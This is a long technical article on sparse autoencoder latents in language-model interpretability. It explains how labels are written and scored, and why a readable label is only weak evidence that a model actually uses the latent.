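# Human interpretability of dictionary latents as weak evidence of model structure

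## What a dictionary latent is and what it means for a model to use one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns a long dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each snapshot of that activity from a few of them. Many latents become active on text with an obvious common theme, such as court citations, DNA sequences or Arabic script, so a person or another language model can write a short description, or label, for each. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its output. Much of its appeal depends on inferring from a latent's clear label that the model computes with what the label describes. A clear label gives that inference some support, though less than it first appears to.

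### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given point in the stack are the activations there, and one can treat a list of n numbers as an arrow in n-dimensional space. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers of each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream:

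stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every part of the model reads from the residual stream through a linear map and writes to it by addition. As the paper notes, one could therefore rotate the whole stream, together with the matrices that read and write it, without changing the model's behavior. This means no single coordinate of the stream is special, and there is little reason to expect one to represent a single concept.

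Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model studied at Anthropic that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This neuron was in the MLP, where there is some reason to expect individual neurons to have a single meaning, because each passes through a nonlinear function on its own.

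The usual explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to pass five input quantities through two dimensions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). When the inputs were dense, the network kept the two most important quantities and dropped the other three. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five, as the points of a pentagon. Storing quantities this way causes interference, because activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours, but this does little harm if the quantities seldom occur together.

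Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. They add that dictionary methods can find readable latents even where there is no superposition. Polysemantic neurons do not settle the matter either, because a neuron that responds to several contexts can predict better than one that responds to a single context, even when there is no hidden set of clean directions. Bricken and colleagues worked through a case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next token. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron fires in only one context, and falls to ln 2, about 0.7, if it fires in two.

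### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose all the same that each activation is the sum of a few directions from a long list. The task is then to find the list, a problem that mathematicians call sparse dictionary learning. An SAE attacks it with one hidden layer. Apart from the letters, the equations are those that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give for the basic design:

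f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x is the activation, with n numbers, and f holds the values of the m latents, with m usually much larger than n. The encoder matrix E and the bias b produce a raw score for each latent, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. A latent is active when its value is above zero. The columns of D are the decoder directions, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant c. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes the sum of the latents' values, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. Most implementations also fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to match, without making the latents any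 sparser.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours in a two-dimensional space. We can give the three latents directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for green and (−0.5, −0.87) for blue. The encoder uses the same directions, with all constants at zero. For the activation x = (−0.9, 1.8), the raw scores are −0.9, 2.01 and −1.11, so after ReLU only green is active, with the value 2.01. The reconstruction is 2.01 times the green direction, or (−1.00, 1.74), and the squared error is about 0.015. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.20 and the loss is about 0.22.

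A rival dictionary with latents along (−1, 0) and (0, 1) would reconstruct the same activation perfectly, using two active latents with values 0.9 and 1.8. Its loss would be 0.27, which is higher than the loss with the single green latent. If λ were 0.01 instead, the pair would have the lower loss, at 0.027 against 0.035 for green. Only λ, which the researcher chooses, differs between the two cases; the activation and the network that produced it are the same. The loss also has no term for what later layers do with x. An SAE of this kind learns to describe activations with low loss, which doesn't establish whether its description matches the way the model goes on to compute.

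Later designs change how the SAE limits latent activity. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest-scoring latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a version that applies this limit across a whole batch, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, below which its value is zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. He and colleagues used JumpReLU for their SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

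### How latents came to have labels

People can't interpret a direction in 512 dimensions by looking at it, so researchers interpret a latent through text. They run a large corpus through the model, record the latent's value on every token, and look at the passages where it is highest. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) automated this interpretation in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They cut 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, took the 20 on which a latent was most active, showed five of these to GPT-4, and asked it to explain when the latent fires. Its explanations included "legal terms and court case references" and words that begin with "w". They then scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the latent's activity.

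By that score the latents, from small open models called Pythia, were more readable than single coordinates, random directions or the output of two older statistical methods. Their lead was wide in early layers but almost gone in the last. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the contribution of a latent that was active on apostrophes, the model's prediction of the "s" after the apostrophe in words like "let's" fell most. They could also change the model's answers to sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to ___" to a target output with fewer edits to latents than to principal components. They concluded from these results that a scalable method that needs no human labels for training can resolve superposition in language models. But the reconstruction was far from complete. When they replaced the real activations in one layer of the smallest Pythia model with it, perplexity, a measure of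 how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the team closely studied one with 4,096 latents. One author rated 162 latents and neurons for readability at several levels of activity, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite readable. The SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of what the MLP contributed to the model's predictions. Claude, Anthropic's language model, was also asked to judge from the label alone whether a latent or neuron promotes a given next token. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

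That last test covers more than the text that a latent is active on, and neither group relied on labels alone. Their conclusions also differed in strength. Bricken and colleagues held that latents are a better unit of analysis than neurons and that the model uses them. They said they were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of such units or whether the units are a convenient description after the fact.

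### Four claims behind one label

The best-documented latent in the Anthropic study is number 3450 in the dictionary of 4,096, with the label "Arabic script". Someone who hears that label may take it to mean any of these:

1. The latent is active on text in Arabic script.
2. The model's activations carry the information that a text is in Arabic script.
3. Later computation changes when the latent's contribution changes.
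4. The latent is a unit: no other way to split the activations describes the computation better.

The claim about activity holds up well, though less so when the latent is barely active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% where the latent's value is high and 25% where it is barely active. The latent is also inactive on some Arabic text, including several cases of the prefix "al-", the definite article.

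If the latent tracks Arabic script, the activations must contain that information, because the encoder has no other input. This is a modest finding, since a network can carry information that it never uses. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noted in 2021 that whatever one layer writes to the residual stream stays there until another removes it, and the stream begins with the identity of the token itself. An SAE could therefore detect from the stream that a token is Arabic whether or not any later layer needed that information.

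Showing that a latent affects later computation requires an intervention. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero throughout a passage and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share. They also fixed the latent at its highest observed value after a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the model's continuation changed in line with the label. Here, a model uses a latent when changing the latent's contribution within its normal range changes what later layers compute. The test is unusually clean in this one-layer model because the only later computation is the step to the output. The latent would also have passed if removing it had damaged something other than Arabic, but its label would then have been misleading. A label's causal faithfulness is how correctly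 it describes what the latent does to later computation.

The claim that the latent is a unit is the hardest to support. Where latent 3450 is inactive on the prefix "al-", a related latent, 3134, is active instead. Where the tokenizer splits an Arabic letter in two, latent 3399 responds to the first half and 3450 to the second. The number of latents for a concept can also depend on the size of the dictionary. Base64, a way of writing computer data as plain characters, has one latent in a dictionary of 512, three in one of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an ideal, very fine set of latents exists and that smaller dictionaries summarise it. But when Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, reconstruction and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no sharp bend to indicate a natural dictionary. They took this as some evidence against a single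 correct decomposition.

However, similar latents recur across training runs. When a second model was trained from a different random start, an SAE on it produced an Arabic latent whose activity correlates at 0.91 with the original's. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation with the closest match was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. But the two models had the same design and learned from the same text, so much of the recurrence could be due to the text.

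### What a readable label adds

Most latents get a label and far fewer get the close study that the Arabic one received. For the rest, the question is how much the label alone should raise one's confidence that the model uses the latent. Probability theory has a standard form for this:

odds(used, given readable) = odds(used) × P(readable | used) / P(readable | not used)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Its numerator is the probability that a latent is readable if the model uses it, and its denominator is the probability that it is readable if the model does not. Readability is evidence of use only to the extent that unused latents are less likely to be readable than used ones. If both are equally likely to be readable, the ratio is one, and even an apt label is no evidence of use. A report that most latents in a dictionary have good labels therefore doesn't establish that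 the model uses them, because it mixes the two groups and gives no estimate of the denominator.

There is reason to think the lower figure is not small, because text has a great deal of structure before any model learns from it, and an SAE can pick up that structure from activations that merely carry it. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of their model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned, and then trained another SAE on it. Many of the resulting latents were still readable as detectors of single tokens such as "file" or "nature", but the researchers found no interpretation of the others that made much sense. This suggests that the ratio depends on the kind of label, and that "Arabic script" is stronger evidence than "the word file". The inspection was informal and covered one very small model, but later controls with random weights have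 quantified the comparison. Even those controls are indirect, because the formula concerns latents that a trained network happens to ignore, and these may differ from the latents of a network that has learned nothing.

Readability is even weaker evidence that a latent is a unit. The small dictionary has a single base64 latent, and the larger one replaces it with three, for letters, digits, and strings that encode ordinary text. All four are readable and have good labels, although the two dictionaries split the same activity in competing ways.

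## How latents are labelled and how the labels are scored

A large dictionary has far more latents than people can read through, so language models now write most of the labels and score them too. The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model, given only the label, predicts where the latent is active. Most claims that a whole dictionary is interpretable are based on such scores.

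### From activating texts to a label

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an open-source version of the pipeline in July 2024. It starts by recording each latent's values across a corpus. Researchers then put some of the activating texts in a prompt, with double angle brackets around the active tokens, and a language model called the explainer writes a label. In one example the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a sensible label would be "idioms". A second language model, the judge, then uses the label to predict the latent's activity on texts the explainer hasn't seen.

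Studies prompt the explainer differently. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) showed it the ten texts with the highest activity, each 32 tokens long, and asked for one or two sentences. They also told it to say when the pattern was unclear. EleutherAI tried additions such as the strength of each activation, step-by-step reasoning, and a list of the output tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes. None of these raised the scores much, and the labels tended to become vaguer.

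### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The original scoring method is simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 to grade labels for neurons. The judge reads the label and a text, and predicts the latent's value on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Cunningham and colleagues used this method and list the results for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. The label about words that begin with "w" scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references", which sounds just as clear, scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

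Simulation tends to give high scores to labels that are too broad. EleutherAI discusses a latent that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test texts contain 1,000 tokens, and the latent has the value 1 on five of them and 0 on the rest. A judge with the label "the word 'stop'" will predict 1 for every "stop". If the texts contain only one other "stop", the correlation is 0.91. If they contain twenty others, the correlation for the same label falls to 0.44. Ordinary text seldom contains enough of the right counterexamples to show that the label is too broad.

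Simulation is also expensive. EleutherAI's prompts for five test texts took about 24,000 tokens with simulation and about 700 with either of two simpler tasks, detection and fuzzing. The group estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million latents from GPT-2, a small older model, would cost \$1,300 with an open model as the judge, compared with about \$200,000 with earlier methods. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues later described both tasks, which are now in common use, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

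In detection, the judge sees whole texts and predicts which ones activate the latent. For each latent, EleutherAI sorted the activating texts into ten bands by activation strength, took five from each band, and added twenty random texts on which the latent was inactive. The detection score is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of activating and non-activating texts that the judge classifies correctly.

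Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. Every text activates the latent, but some have brackets around the wrong tokens, and the judge decides whether the marking is correct. This should catch labels that describe a text's general topic but miss what the latent responds to within it. EleutherAI found that its judge did very badly on the wrongly marked texts, even though the wrong tokens were random, and suspected that the task was too hard for it.

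The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the three tasks overlap, but a latent can score well on one and poorly on another.

### Top texts, random texts and the range between

The choice of test texts can change a score a lot. Cunningham and colleagues reported "top-and-random" scores, which combine the texts where a latent is most active with texts picked at random. Labels tend to score higher on the top texts because these contain the latent's largest values, and a judge that predicts large differences correctly gets a higher correlation. In random text the latent is inactive on nearly every token, and its value is usually low where it is active. Labels fit worst at these low values, as the Arabic latent showed. The explainer has also usually written the label from top texts, so testing the label on more of them is fairly easy.

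Van der Ben and colleagues' results suggest that the drop can be steep. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.71 when they used the ten texts that activated each latent most strongly. Five random draws of ten texts from the top hundred gave averages between −0.12 and 0.52, even though all of these texts were still near the top of the range. Some of the drop may be due to how the team implemented simulation, because the paper describes predictions for each token but its printed prompt calls for one number per text.

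Sampling texts across the whole range of activity gives a fairer test, and it also changes the labels. EleutherAI compared labels written from the top ten, twenty or forty texts with labels written from texts at all strengths. On the GPT-2 latents, labels from top texts were too narrow and did worse over the full range. Labels from a wider sample were more accurate at low activity, though still less accurate there than near the maximum. However, a label that has to cover weak activity can become too broad to be informative. A high score for a label based on top texts is therefore good evidence about the latent's strongest activity, and much weaker evidence about the rest.

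### What a 90% score means for a rare latent

Most tests also contain a much higher proportion of activating texts than ordinary text does. Suppose a judge using a label accepts 90% of activating texts and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 90% of the time. Now suppose it uses the same label on 100,000 ordinary texts, and the latent is active in one out of every 1,000. The judge accepts 90 of the 100 activating texts and 9,990 of the 99,900 others. Only 90 of the 10,080 texts it accepts, or about 0.9%, activate the latent.

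In general, if p is the share of texts that activate the latent, r the share of these that the judge accepts, and a the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged texts that are right = rp / (rp + a(1 − p))

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct. A small test can't tell those two rates apart. A judge that makes no mistakes on twenty non-activating texts could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

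A rate of one text in 1,000 is not extreme. Van der Ben and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with an average of 160 active per token. The average latent is therefore active on 0.24% of tokens. If activity were spread evenly, a latent would be active in about 7.5% of 32-token texts, and 42% of the flags in the example above would be correct. But a minority of very active latents raises such averages a lot. The team had to sample 2,000 latents to obtain about 250 that passed its activity threshold on any of 10,000 texts.

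The measured false-alarm rate is probably also too low, since a random text is usually unrelated to the latent's topic and easy to reject. EleutherAI proposed harder negatives, taken from texts that activate latents with similar decoder directions, but had not yet dealt with cases where two such latents are active together. It also asked a model to write new texts from each label, and for many labels none of the texts activated the latent.

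A 90% score is still informative. The judge in the example is nine times as likely to accept an activating text as a non-activating one, so the label captures a real pattern in what activates the latent. But the label can't serve as a definition of when the latent is active.

### Scoring a latent without a label

A low score may be due to the latent, the explainer or the judge. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) removed the explainer. They count a latent as interpretable if a person who has seen a few examples can tell activating texts from non-activating ones, even if no one can put the pattern into words.

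In their main test, a judge sees five texts of 32 tokens each and has to pick out the intruder. Four of the texts activate the latent, all at levels within the same tenth of its activity range, and the intruder activates only other latents. Brackets mark the active tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The authors acted as the human judges on 105 latents from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%.

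Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores largely agreed with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the 105 latents, though the humans mostly found the latents easier. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. Each person saw only three to five puzzles per latent in that comparison, and both had designed the study, so outside readers might agree less. The size of the judge model also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27% of the time.

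Among the label-based scores, fuzzing correlated with human intruder scores at 0.77, but detection at only 0.48. When a model judged the intruder test instead, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.56, and fuzzing also correlated more strongly than detection in dictionaries for two other models. This may be partly because fuzzing and the intruder test both put brackets around particular tokens, while detection doesn't. Still, the agreement is close enough to suggest that label-based scores don't just measure how well the explainer writes.

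Paulo and Belrose also used the intruder test to check whether a latent means the same thing at every activation strength. This time all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different strength band. If latents were on-off detectors of a single concept, the judge could only guess and would be right about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the odd text 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest band and one from the weakest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not both binary and monosemantic, which is a problem for any label that describes a latent in a single phrase without mentioning degree.

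### How far the scores repeat

Two studies from 2026 tested whether the scores are stable, and their results seem to conflict at first. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Its auto-interpretability test picks 1,000 latents at random, labels them, and has a judge predict which held-out texts activate each one. Chanin ran the test five times with different random seeds on one SAE with about 65,000 latents, from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004, or about 0.5% of the score. For three other SAEs, on Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama models, the standard deviation was about 0.4% of the score. Chanin calculates that if two SAEs are each tested once, a gap of more than 0.016 between their scores is unlikely to be noise from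 the test.

Van der Ben and colleagues studied the scores of individual latents, usually about 250 at a time. They varied one part of the pipeline while keeping the others fixed: the corpus (four options), the random draw of activating texts (five), the explainer (two) or the wording of the label (three paraphrases). They calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if each latent keeps its score from one run to the next, and near zero if the differences in score between latents are mostly noise. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

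| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of activating texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording the label made little difference to simulation or detection scores, but a new draw of texts almost completely changed how the latents ranked. One Pythia latent received nearly identical labels in all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. For both simulation and detection, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Some variation between corpora may be legitimate, since a latent for computer code will behave differently on Wikipedia, but that doesn't explain the poor agreement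 between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text.

The team also compared these effects with the effect of SAE design, using three designs on each model. In the paper's full table, design accounts for no more than 3% of the variance in any score, apart from 15% for detection on Apertus. The sample of texts accounts for 50% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia (59% in the main text). The team calls these estimates approximate because it did not test every combination of choices. It also could not match latents across designs, so it compared whole distributions instead.

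Averaging explains much of the apparent conflict. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 latents for all five runs, the average moved by only about 0.002. If the errors were independent, the average could have been this stable even with each latent's score moving by 0.06 between runs. Van der Ben and colleagues used small tests, with at most ten activating and ten non-activating texts per latent for detection. If the judge's answer on one text changes, the latent's score moves by 0.05, which is about as much as the latents differed from one another in the draws on Pythia. Larger tests would probably make individual scores steadier. An average over a dictionary is fairly repeatable under a fixed procedure, but a single latent's score from a small test is not a sound basis for choosing it over another.

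Even average auto-interpretability scores are of limited use for comparing similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each. The differences in score between variants were too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs and between checkpoints of the same run.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin notes that an arbitrary function of the latents would pass a repeatability test as long as it gave the same answer each time. He could check the validity of some other SAEBench tests on synthetic data, where the directions that generated the activations are known, but the auto-interpretability score needs real language, so he could not check it that way. Van der Ben and colleagues say that they studied reliability, not validity. Stability also isn't a good guide to which task to trust. Detection was the most stable score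 in their study, but it agreed least with human judges in the work of Paulo and Belrose. Fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable throughout, agreed with the judges much better.

### Why the score does not depend on later layers

Simulation, detection, fuzzing and the intruder test all compare texts with the latent's activity on them, so they measure how predictable that activity is from text. The encoder computes the activity from the model's activations at a single layer, so deleting every later layer of the model would not change the scores.

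Paulo and Belrose give an indirect sign of how much of this depends on the texts alone. They used a small model that turns texts into lists of numbers and had no access to the network the SAE described. With it, they measured whether a latent's activating texts lay closer to each other than to other texts. After they fine-tuned the model on latents with good fuzzing and detection scores, this measure correlated with the human intruder scores at 0.78, about as well as a large language model's scores did.

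A label about a latent's effect needs a different test. EleutherAI describes a latent that is active on assorted function words and punctuation, and whose decoder direction promotes "she" and "her". The explainer, given the promoted words, produced a label about feminine pronouns. To grade that label, the judge would have to predict when the model becomes more likely to produce such a pronoun, and none of the standard tasks includes that.

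Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent was still active on the same texts but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The auto-interpretability score was 0.790 both before and after the shuffle. But the score on RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity in the model's output without changing others, fell from 0.697 to 0.290, level with an SAE whose weights were random.

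## Tests in which a convincing label fails on new text

A label summarises the texts its author saw. Many labels that looked convincing have failed when researchers tested them on other datasets, newly written texts or texts designed to break them, and this problem predates SAEs.

### One direction with several apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that gave a neuron its highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, were questions about what a song means. Those from Wikipedia reported events on particular dates, such as an RAF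 pilot ramming a bomber on 15 September 1940. Those from a collection of novels described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

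This happens because top examples show only the part of a direction that the dataset covers. Suppose a direction's score is 0.6 times a sentence's resemblance to a question about a song, plus 0.8 times its resemblance to a dated report. Quora has almost no dated reports, so its top ten sentences are questions about songs. Wikipedia has almost no questions about songs, so its top ten are dated reports. Each list has a clear theme, but neither theme describes the whole direction. The datasets do lie in separate regions of BERT's activation space, since a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from using only its activations.

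BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close to each other and share a theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, as often as they did for neurons. By the likelihood ratio, a readable set of top sentences was therefore no evidence that a neuron was special. The samples were small, with 25 neurons and 33 random directions.

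SAE latents have some protection against this illusion. A BERT neuron has ten top-activating sentences in every dataset, even one where all its activations are low, whereas a latent can be inactive on a whole dataset. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations did not overlap, so one of the two themes came from clearly weaker activity. Cunningham and colleagues also found that latents were more readable than random directions, which BERT's neurons were not. But a label based on one corpus still covers only what that corpus contains.

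### False alarms and misses

On new text, a latent may be active where its label doesn't apply or inactive where it does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels for both errors. They read each label as a claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to a concept. They also tested a causal reading, that the neuron carries the concept to later computation. If it does, intervening on the neuron should change how the model handles the concept.

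The labels were GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, from the OpenAI project that introduced simulation scoring. Even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect. However, most neurons are polysemantic, so a short label was likely to miss part of what a neuron does, and the result may not carry over to latents.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for misses, which are texts that fit a latent's label but leave the latent inactive. They measured each latent's sensitivity, which is how reliably it becomes active on text that resembles its known activating examples. The standard detection test seldom catches misses because its non-activating texts are mostly random and rarely fit the label.

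For each latent, Tian and colleagues collected 15 short excerpts in which it was active, including ten from its strongest activations. They marked the active tokens and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts that shared the excerpts' common properties and were as varied. In the paper's example, a latent is active on "watermelon" in sentences about prices, recipes and cravings, and the model writes new sentences about watermelons. The sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activate the latent. The prompt contained no label, so a poor label could not lower the score. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

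The main test used a dictionary of about one million latents from Gemma Scope, trained on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Of the 2,061 latents the team could test, 1,347 had auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Most of these were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Each latent had only ten new texts, so some low scores will be due to chance. But if every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.86, about the average for dictionaries of this size, and the ten texts were independent, only about ten of the 1,347 would be expected to score one half or lower.

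Annotators checked whether the generated texts that failed to activate a latent resembled the latent's known examples. Without knowing which texts were generated, they rated 79% of 62 such texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, almost the same as the 83% for real activating texts, and only one "unrelated". Some failures may still come from the method. Eight latents with high auto-interpretability scores were inactive on all ten texts, and for three of them the reason may be that the new texts began with the target words, so the model had no earlier context to use.

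Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with one million. One known cause of misses is absorption, in which a latent for a general concept, such as mathematics, stays inactive when a latent for a more specific one, such as algebra, is active. A larger dictionary has a greater number of specific latents that could cause this.

These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. The team tested only latents that had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and stayed active on at least 90% of their examples after the team shortened the text. These rules excluded 51% of the sampled latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger one. The remaining latents are therefore active more often than average and probably simpler, since they don't depend on long contexts. The decline with size held when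 the team changed the 90% cutoff and when it adjusted for how often latents were active.

A miss matters most when someone uses a latent to monitor a model or explain its behavior. If a latent labeled "harmful requests" is active on only half of such requests, a study of its effects covers only that half. The model may process the rest through other latents, or in a way the dictionary doesn't capture.

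### Paraphrases and the cutoff in TopK dictionaries

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity, which is how often a latent that is active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and grouped the latents by frequency. They called latents "rare" if they were active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, though many latents in large dictionaries are active less often than that. When they enlarged the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and also raised k, the number that may be active at once, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585. The sensitivity of common latents, which are active at least half the time, stayed above 0.95.

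The team then varied dictionary size and k separately, with three training runs for each of nine combinations. Each figure below is the average sensitivity of rare latents over all settings of the other factor.

| Factor | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Almost all of the decline came from increasing k. Only the k highest-scoring latents are active, so a very small change in score can make the lowest of them inactive. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 3.2, 1.04 and 1.03. A rewording that lowers the third score to 1.02 makes that latent inactive, although the evidence for it has barely changed. As k rose from 32 to 128, the share of texts with a gap of less than 0.01 at the cutoff rose from 10% to 54%. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out after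 94% of rewordings, and those furthest from it after 0.6%. Reconstruction also improved as k rose, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would have produced the least reliable rare latents.

Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite: sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose when more latents were active per token. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The Gemma Scope dictionaries are much larger and give each latent its own threshold, so the number of active latents per token isn't fixed. The frequency groups are also hard to compare. The average latent is active on up to 4% of tokens with k at 128 and 3,072 latents, but on at most 0.26% with k at 32 and 12,288 latents, so the "rare" group contains quite different parts of the two dictionaries. Neither study gives a general rule for how sensitivity changes with scale.

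Training the SAE to keep active latents ranked above their closest competitors after rewording raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points, with little loss in reconstruction quality. Some misses are therefore due to how the SAE selects latents, and better training can reduce them. Huang, Jiang and colleagues note that some latents may respond to the wording itself, which a paraphrase is supposed to change. If such a latent stops firing, that is a failure only if its label describes the text's meaning.

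### Latents chosen as detectors of reasoning

Labels for abstract behavior are especially likely to reflect wording rather than meaning. Models that write out their steps before answering tend to use phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so a latent that responds to these phrases will be more active on reasoning than on most other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that researchers would select as reasoning latents because of this difference in activity.

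They compared written-out reasoning, from either a set of hard mathematics problems or a set of general questions, with ordinary text from the Pile. For each latent, they took its highest value in each 64-token text and calculated Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The team kept the 100 latents with the highest d for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In the main experiments, the average d of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

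The candidates were nevertheless rather weak detectors of reasoning text. When the team ranked latents in one Gemma model by another measure, the top 100 had an average d of 0.83. In comparisons of one reasoning text with one ordinary text, these latents had the higher value on the reasoning text only 67% of the time on average. The choice of dataset also strongly affected which latents became candidates, as it had for BERT. In six comparisons on Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates from one reasoning dataset were also among the 100 from the other.

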